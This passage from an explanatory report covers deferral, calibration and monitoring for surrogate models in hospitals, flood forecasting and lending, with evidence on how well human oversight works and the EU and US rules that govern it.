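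In an extreme example from *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), coverage for models of chronic kidney disease fell from 0.97 to as low as 0.22 on a different population, against a target of 0.90. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients, so a rule that deferred only ambiguous cases would have deferred almost none.

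Recalibration can restore the coverage guarantee. When Mehrtens and colleagues moved a tumour-detection model to new clinics, coverage fell below its target, and recalibrating on 1,000 of the new images brought it back. The team has to repeat this at each site, because combined coverage across several hospitals can match the target even when coverage at each hospital does not. For example, if the target is 90% and two hospitals of the same size have coverage of 95% and 85%, their combined coverage is exactly 90%.

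In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) calibrated predictions of death in intensive care separately for patients with and without a certain measurement on record. This reduced the worst group's coverage error in all six comparisons, typically by 1.9 percentage points. When they evaluated hospitals one at a time, the improvement shrank for all three types of model, and for one type the error rose slightly.

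Some versions of conformal prediction adjust continually as new results arrive. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), they can handle any kind of shift in the data, but they guarantee coverage only on average over the whole stream of cases. Coverage could therefore fall below the target for one week's patients and still meet it overall.

### Learning when to defer

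All these signals estimate whether the surrogate is in doubt, but not whether anyone else would do better. Learned deferral trains a model to compare the two. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the ideal rule, which is to defer when

probability that the reviewer is right ≥ probability that the model's best answer is right

If the model's confidence in its prediction for a patient is 70% and reviewers judge 85% of similar patients correctly, the case goes to a reviewer. If the model's confidence is 60% and reviewers judge 55% of similar patients correctly, the model's prediction stands.

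In practice, the model gets one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary answers. Training then minimises

loss = −ln(probability of the true answer) − c × ln(probability of "defer")

where c is 1 if the reviewer was right about that training case and 0 otherwise. The model therefore learns to defer the kinds of case that reviewers get right. This requires a record of reviewers' answers as well as the true ones, and the learned rule can fail if the patients or the reviewers change.

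Most tests of deferral use simulated reviewers, but Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI model alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. A system that learned which cases to send to a radiologist also scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the system could also choose whether to show the radiologist the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred to a radiologist.

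That is a large gain, but the dataset is small, and the researchers had to pool several radiologists' readings into one. A version that was given only the condition in question, and not the image, did as well as any other. A fixed list of who should check for which condition would therefore have been enough here, and a hospital could review such a list in advance.

Reviewers also get tired. Mou and colleagues simulated radiologists whose accuracy declined during the day and partly recovered after breaks. A system that accounted for this fatigue raised the average AUC on chest X-rays from 0.792 to 0.837. The simulation exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller. Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a reviewer has recovered, so it should occasionally send the reviewer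 cases to test for recovery.

### Where a deferred case should go

A doubtful case should go to the target model if the doubt is about fidelity and there is time to run that model. This shows what the target would have decided, but not whether that decision is right. Both models may give a confident wrong answer for a patient whose disease neither was trained on.

A fixed rule suits doubtful cases when there is no time to consult the original model or a person and one kind of error is clearly worse. If a river emulator's forecast is uncertain and the simulation would take six hours, the authority can issue the flood warning anyway. A fixed rule doesn't work when both errors are dangerous, as with a drug that could kill one patient and save another.

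A person is the right choice when the original model may be wrong, or when the decision depends on something outside the data. A nurse can phone a patient and learn that she lives alone and has stopped taking her tablets. But a reviewer who sees only the numbers the model saw, and has only a minute to look at them, may add little.

### The hospital's calculation

The tree disagrees with the risk model on 500 of 10,000 patients. Suppose the hospital defers the 1,000 most doubtful cases, which include 350 of the disagreements. Assume for now that the risk model is always right, so every disagreement is an error by the tree, and also that reviewers wrongly change 3% of the 650 deferred cases that the tree got right.

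| Who decides the 1,000 cases | Errors among the other 9,000 | Errors left uncorrected | New errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tree | 150 | 350 | 0 | 500 |
| Reviewers who correct 80% of errors | 150 | 70 | 20 | 240 |
| Reviewers who correct 40% of errors | 150 | 210 | 20 | 380 |
| The risk model | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

The signal used to choose cases for review matters as much as the reviewers. If 1,000 patients were sent for review at random, they would include only about 50 of the disagreements. The better reviewers would then leave about 490 errors. The weaker ones would leave about 510, more than if no cases were deferred.

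The last row holds only if the risk model is always right. Suppose instead that it is right about 250 of the 350 disputed patients and the tree is right about the other 100. Sending all 350 to the risk model would then correct 250 errors and create 100, leaving 150 fewer errors overall.

The totals also give equal weight to both kinds of error, although the hospital considers a missed patient as bad as 20 unnecessary calls. On that scale, the tree's errors are equivalent to 8,100 unnecessary calls. If the 350 deferred errors contain the same mix as the full 500, 280 of them are missed patients, and phoning all 1,000 deferred patients would cut the total to at most 3,150. The better reviewers would cut it only to between about 3,600 and 4,000, so the hospital would do better to skip the review and phone all the deferred patients.

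### Tests in breast cancer screening

The largest medical tests of deferral come from mammography. The AI systems in these tests hand off cases the same way surrogates do, although they aren't surrogates themselves because they don't imitate a larger model.

A 2025 Dutch study tested a strategy in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and two radiologists read the scan when it isn't. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* reports that the study used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women. Radiologists would still have read 61.9% of the scans, with cancer detection and recalls for further tests about the same as under standard double reading, according to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*. Healthcare in Europe shows that the AI would have missed only one cancer found at screening. One of the researchers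 told RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, that "we're not there yet". The scans were old, so no woman's care depended on the result.

A later study tested a similar idea on current patients. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the scans, after the AI had excluded those it rated low-risk. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls for further tests rose by nearly as much. This is good evidence that deferral can save work without lowering detection.

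The threshold for referring a case has a large effect on workload. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI system sent 1,345 scans for an additional human review, which led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses. A stricter threshold would have sent 896 scans, 449 fewer, and found 10 of the 11 cancers.

### Monitoring after release

A deferral system needs regular checks on the cases it doesn't defer, because they get no other review. The hospital could run the risk model on 200 of these patients, chosen at random, each week. Under the deferral plan above, the tree disagrees with the risk model on 150 of the 9,000 patients it keeps, or 1.7%, so the hospital should expect about three disagreements a week. Ten or more would be very unlikely by chance and a good reason to investigate. Since missed patients matter most, the sample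 should include extra patients whom the tree didn't flag.

A rise in the share of deferred cases is another useful warning. If it goes from 10% to 25%, the patients or the records have probably changed. Conformal coverage can also reveal such changes, as the kidney disease study suggests, but only if the team has the correct answers to check it against. Measuring accuracy requires those answers too, and they can take years to arrive. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists sometimes rejected the AI's warning about a scan, and the researchers need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether those were missed cancers.

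When a surrogate's outputs feed into its next inputs, engineers can also run the full simulation at intervals to correct the accumulated error. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) leaves open whether the intervals should be fixed or depend on an error signal. Suppose each surrogate step takes 5% as long as a full simulation step, and the surrogate runs nine steps for each full one. Ten steps then take as long as 1.45 full steps, about a sevenfold speedup. But the correction may come too late. In the star simulation, running one full solver step in every 50 didn't delay the crash, and Thümmler and Kuroda estimate that about one in three would have been needed.

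### Refitting the surrogate

When the hospital updates its risk model, it should run the transfer data through the new version, refit the tree to the new outputs, and set the deferral threshold again. Conformal prediction also needs recalibration whenever the underlying model changes (You et al.). Until the new tree has passed the same tests as the old one, the hospital can send every case to the risk model.

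Refitting a surrogate on deferred cases can help, since the target has already labelled them and they are the ones that are hard for the surrogate, but it can also make the surrogate worse. Thümmler and Kuroda got both results when they retrained networks on the unfamiliar states reached in their simulations of a collapsing star. Early in the collapse, retraining extended the simulation from 102 steps to 557 before it crashed. After the core had rebounded, retraining cut the average from 64 steps to 6, and all five networks they tried got worse. They think the retraining made the networks more accurate on the unfamiliar states but less accurate on ordinary ones. A hospital that adds deferred patients to its transfer data should therefore keep plenty of typical patients in it, and keep the old tree in case the new one does worse.

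## Why keep human oversight, and how well it works

The hospital's deferral plan depended heavily on how many of the tree's errors its reviewers corrected, and the 80% and 40% figures were only assumptions. Studies measuring what people do when they check a machine's output have found mixed results.

Human oversight means that someone with the authority to change or stop a decision checks it or can step in. Its supporters argue that people have information the model lacks, notice failures that testing missed, stop one mistake from spreading, and can answer to those affected.

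### Information the model doesn't have

Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema every Friday. Anyone who hears that he broke his leg on Thursday should overrule its prediction for the next day. Psychologists use this broken-leg case to show how a person with one extra fact can predict better than a good formula. Surrogates are especially likely to miss such facts, because a decision tree with ten questions uses nothing else in a patient's record.

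But people also overrule formulas on a hunch, and the model can be the one with the extra information. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an emergency department patient whose illness an OpenAI model correctly identified as likely caused by lupus, based on a history of the disease in the medical records.

Whether a reviewer helps overall depends on three numbers. Let a be the model's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

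accuracy with the reviewer = a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × r

The reviewer raises accuracy only if (1 − a) × r is greater than a × h. With h at 3%, as in the hospital's plan, the break-even points are:

| Model's accuracy on the reviewed cases | Share of its errors the reviewer must correct |
| --- | --- |
| 65% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 98% | Impossible |

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. This is a strong argument against having people check every output of an accurate model, but a much weaker one against having them check only doubtful cases. The tree was correct for 65% of the deferred patients, so even poor reviewers would do better on those cases. Like the hospital's error totals, though, the formula counts a missed patient and an unnecessary call equally.

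### Failures that give no warning

The river emulator predicted a lower river level after 200 mm of rain than after 80 mm. Any engineer who looked at that forecast would have known it was wrong, but software that checked only whether the number was within a normal range would have accepted it. Human checks work best in cases like this, where the error is obvious and the person has time to look.

Many errors are less obvious, and some leave no time for a person to correct them. In one of the simulated drone collisions, the advisory switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right one a few seconds before impact. A remote pilot could hardly have worked out which turn was correct that quickly. People have to check systems like this before release.

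In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it and catch its errors. In a series of randomised experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The models gave identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether participants could see how they worked. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at following it when that would have helped. When the model made a sizable mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

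The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so nurses with a familiar kind of patient might do better. The result is also little evidence for or against Rudin's case for readable models, which rests largely on developers finding faults while they build, when they can study a model for weeks. A reviewer may have a minute per case. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that its nurses will catch the tree's mistakes just because they can read it.

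### One error repeated everywhere

Suppose ten lenders all use the same surrogate, and it wrongly refuses 10% of the people who would have repaid. All ten lenders refuse the same people, who can't borrow anywhere. If each lender used its own model, with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes, almost nobody would be wrongly refused by all ten.

Suppose each of the ten lenders has a reviewer who overturns 40% of wrongful refusals. If the reviewers judge independently, the chance that all ten uphold the refusals of a good applicant whom every lender turned down is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The share of good applicants refused everywhere falls from 10% to about 0.06%. So even reviewers who each miss most wrongful refusals can together greatly reduce the number of good applicants who can't get a loan from any lender.

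The benefit of human review depends on reviewers making independent judgments, but reviewers who read the same score and explanation from the same software will tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten reviewers always reached the same view, 6% of good applicants would still find no lender willing to approve them. Lenders could also get much of the benefit by using different models from one another, although the AI weather models showed that separately built models can still fail on the same events.

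### Someone who can answer for the decision

Someone who is refused a loan may want to talk to a person who can hear her side, correct a mistake in her file and take responsibility for the outcome. Greater accuracy doesn't remove this need, because even if a model is right 99% of the time, the 1% of people it gets wrong still need someone to appeal to.

One objection is that a reviewer who has 90 seconds per case and no real power to disagree can't be accountable for the decisions and mainly serves to take the blame. Critics call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Another objection is that accountability doesn't require someone to review each case. A hospital's medical director can be accountable for choosing to use the tree, and staff can review only contested decisions.

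Appeals work reasonably well for loans, because the applicant knows the lender refused her. They would do little for the high-risk patients the tree missed, because those patients never learn that the risk model would have put them on the list. An institution has to look for harm that the people affected can't see, as the hospital would with its weekly sample.

### A deliberately biased model

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) ran the clearest medical test of it in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. They gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician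 saw nine cases, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to favour a diagnosis of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray. On average, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI.

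| AI shown to the clinician | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

The 2.2-point difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The explanations had also plainly shown the problem. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a heat map that highlighted low bone density, which is common in old age but has nothing to do with pneumonia.

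The biased model did much more harm than the ordinary model did good. A hospital's model might behave like the ordinary one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. If clinicians saw explanations, the harm would cancel out the benefit when the model was biased for about a third of patients (4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1)). Without explanations, that share would be about a fifth.

These were survey cases, so clinicians couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and nobody's health depended on the answer. They took the survey between April 2022 and January 2023, when few had much experience with AI, and their trust in it may have risen or fallen since. The study is still direct evidence against relying on explanations to help doctors notice that a model is biased.

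### Whether explanations help reviewers

Other medical studies find small effects from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

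Another of the eight studies compared LIME, the local surrogate method, with counterfactual explanations, which show what would have had to be different to change the output. The 118 participants understood the counterfactual explanations significantly better than LIME's, and trusted and liked them significantly more. However, the participants weren't clinicians, and a person can like and trust an explanation without making better decisions.

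*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for simulated patients. An AI suggestion changed their prescriptions significantly, but an explanation listing the inputs behind it had no additional influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions, so a hospital can't find out whether explanations work by asking its staff.

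Some studies with better results leave out the model's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct. An explanation that made people follow any advice, good or bad, would therefore have looked just as successful. A test of whether explanations help people oversee a model has to include the model's mistakes, in roughly the proportion that reviewers will encounter.

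### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with AI agents finding the papers and extracting the data. Both use a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

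g = (average score of the human–AI team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average human-AI team does better than about 70% of people working alone. A g of −0.35 means that the average team does worse than about 64% of results from the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. So AI usually helps people, but adding a person often makes the results worse than the AI's alone.

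In the 2024 results, teams did better than either the people or the AI alone when the people were stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In the 2026 analysis, teams beat unaided people by more when the AI was the stronger partner. That would be expected if much of the teams' advantage came from people copying a better machine.

Two of its other findings are more encouraging. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits Sun, Strong and Noble's chest X-ray experiment, where accuracy rose most when the system chose both who decided and what the radiologist saw. Teams also gained more over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. That conflicts with the medical studies, but it compares separate experiments, which may have differed in many ways besides the explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their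 work exploratory.

The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one hospital or bank. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a test of the AI alone, and only those can show whether the person added anything. The 2026 analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is probably the better guide to models like the hospital's tree. Neither analysis measures how years of relying on AI affect a reviewer's skills.

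The hospital could reasonably give its nurses a task that the tree can't do, such as phoning the patient, which produces new information. A nurse who is only asked whether she agrees with a score of 30% may copy it or guess.

### When the model is much better than the reviewer

The strongest evidence against human override now comes from diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians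 47%.

If the errors were independent, those figures imply that the AI alone would be right on 53% of the hard cases (0.83 × 0.64) and the physician alone on 6% (0.17 × 0.36). A physician who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would therefore introduce about nine errors for each one she corrected. Even if physicians were right on all the cases that the AI got wrong, she would introduce almost four errors for each one she corrected.

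A supporter of oversight can fairly reply that the physicians worked alone on simulated cases, without specialist teams, and that nobody measured patient outcomes. The physicians also had to find the diagnosis themselves, which is harder than checking one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still see that it doesn't fit the rash once the AI suggests it. If the doctor's errors were independent of the AI's, a doctor who always knew when to overrule the AI would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. The study doesn't show that doctors can do this, and the other experiments give little reason to expect it.

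The result also concerns one very capable system, so it doesn't transfer to a small student or a surrogate tree, which may be far less accurate. If anything, it strengthens the case for sending a surrogate's doubtful cases to the target model when the target is much more accurate than the available reviewers.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 40 such policies and found two flaws. People can't do the oversight the policies require, and the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can buy a doubtful tool, require an official to review its output, and treat the problem as solved. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

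A 2016 ruling on the COMPAS risk score illustrates his concern. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided that the score wasn't the deciding factor and came with written warnings about its limits. Neither the defendant nor the judge could inspect the formula, so the safeguard relied on the judge to give the right weight to a score without knowing how it was calculated.

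Working conditions also weaken human oversight. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Governments have still kept adopting rules that require human oversight. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in US plans for AI in government, both in the White House's policy framework and in state bills.

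Green proposes replacing human oversight with a two-stage "institutional oversight." Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public then reviews that justification through a democratic process, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without approval.

This proposal rightly makes institutions justify a model before they use it. A court system would have had to explain, before scoring any defendant, why it needed a secret formula when a list of three rules had similar error rates. The proposal also has drawbacks. Public review is slow, and a flood authority that needs to replace a broken emulator before the next storm can't wait for a consultation. Voters and elected officials may approve a bad tool because it is cheap, or reject a good one because it sounds sinister. The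 proposal is also meant for governments, so a private hospital or lender would need a substitute, such as a board that includes patients or borrowers.

Approval in advance can't deal with the broken-leg case either, because however good the justification, some patient's case will involve a relevant fact that no model includes. Green's argument is therefore best read as a case against relying on a reviewer as the main safeguard, and it leaves room for reviewers who have been shown to help.

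### Testing the person and the model together

If nobody knows whether oversight works, a trial can test it. The trial needs to evaluate the model and its reviewers together, just as doctors evaluate a drug and surgery together when patients will get both. The best example comes from Sweden.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted scans by risk, so that most needed only one radiologist. The trial included 105,934 women, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

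| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists also had fewer scans to read. The last row matters most to patients, because cancers that appear between screenings tend to be more dangerous. The difference in that row was small enough to be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support was no worse. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the AI group also had fewer of the larger and more aggressive cancers between screenings.

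Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from detecting slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught in time, or that would never have caused harm. The percentages imply that screening caught about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, but that the AI group had only about 11 fewer cancers between screenings.

The trial showed that this combination of software and people, with this division of work, did at least as well as the existing service, which is what a health authority needs to know when deciding what to adopt. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed. The AI wasn't a surrogate, but the same kind of trial would work for one.

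The hospital could do something similar with its tree on a smaller scale. It could randomly assign past cases to the tree alone, nurses alone, or nurses who see the tree's output. Comparing the decisions from each group with what happened to the patients would show whether nurses using the tree do better than both the tree alone and nurses alone, which most studies don't check.

It could also keep measuring after release by planting past cases with known answers in the nurses' ordinary queue, including some that the tree got wrong. Airport security uses this method, adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage to see whether staff notice. If nurses corrected 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of r would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. That would rule out the 80% in the hospital's more hopeful plan. The planted cases must also include many that the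 tree got right, both to measure h and to stop nurses from learning to reject everything.

### EU rules on oversight in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

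None of these duties applies yet. Those for credit scoring and many uses in courts and policing were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
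| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender that replaced its old credit model with a distilled student in 2028 would arguably be making such a change, and should take legal advice before relying on the exemption. The regulation affects aviation indirectly, by requiring the authorities to take Article 14 and related requirements into account when they write rules on AI safety components.

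The same regulation loosened a duty to train staff. Organisations once had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers should catch. A bank could formally meet the article's requirements with reviewers who approve nearly everything, which is what Green warned about.

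### Explaining credit decisions under EU and US law

EU data protection law gives people some rights over fully automated decisions with serious effects, including the right to have a person step in. Adding a nominal reviewer doesn't necessarily remove those rights. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

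In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her the formula would not be enough, but telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result could be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides what she can see.

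The word "actually" is a problem for explanatory surrogates, because a surrogate can reach the same decision as its target for different reasons. A lender would be safer testing the credit model directly, by running it on changed versions of the applicant's data to see what would have altered the result. This doesn't require a surrogate, but the lender has to try enough changes, including changes made two at a time.

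US credit law requires lenders to explain refusals, whether or not the decision was automated. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to meet internal standards or fell short of a required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Lenders that use complex models are not exempt, so a lender that can't trace the reasons for its model's decisions has a legal problem as well as a technical one. Even accurate reasons can mislead, as when software splits a joint penalty in two and the penalty drops off the list of reasons.

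In 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked US banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who have no stake in the model and enough influence to get it changed. They also called for validation before use and monitoring afterwards. Regulators revise guidance more easily than law, so a bank should work from the current text.

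Under effective challenge, people focus on examining the model, which they have the time and data to do, and rely less on a clerk to catch its mistakes one at a time. A surrogate counts as a separate model under this approach, so a bank that had validated its credit model would still have to validate the student model that replaced it. The validators would need the authority to make the bank return to the original model.
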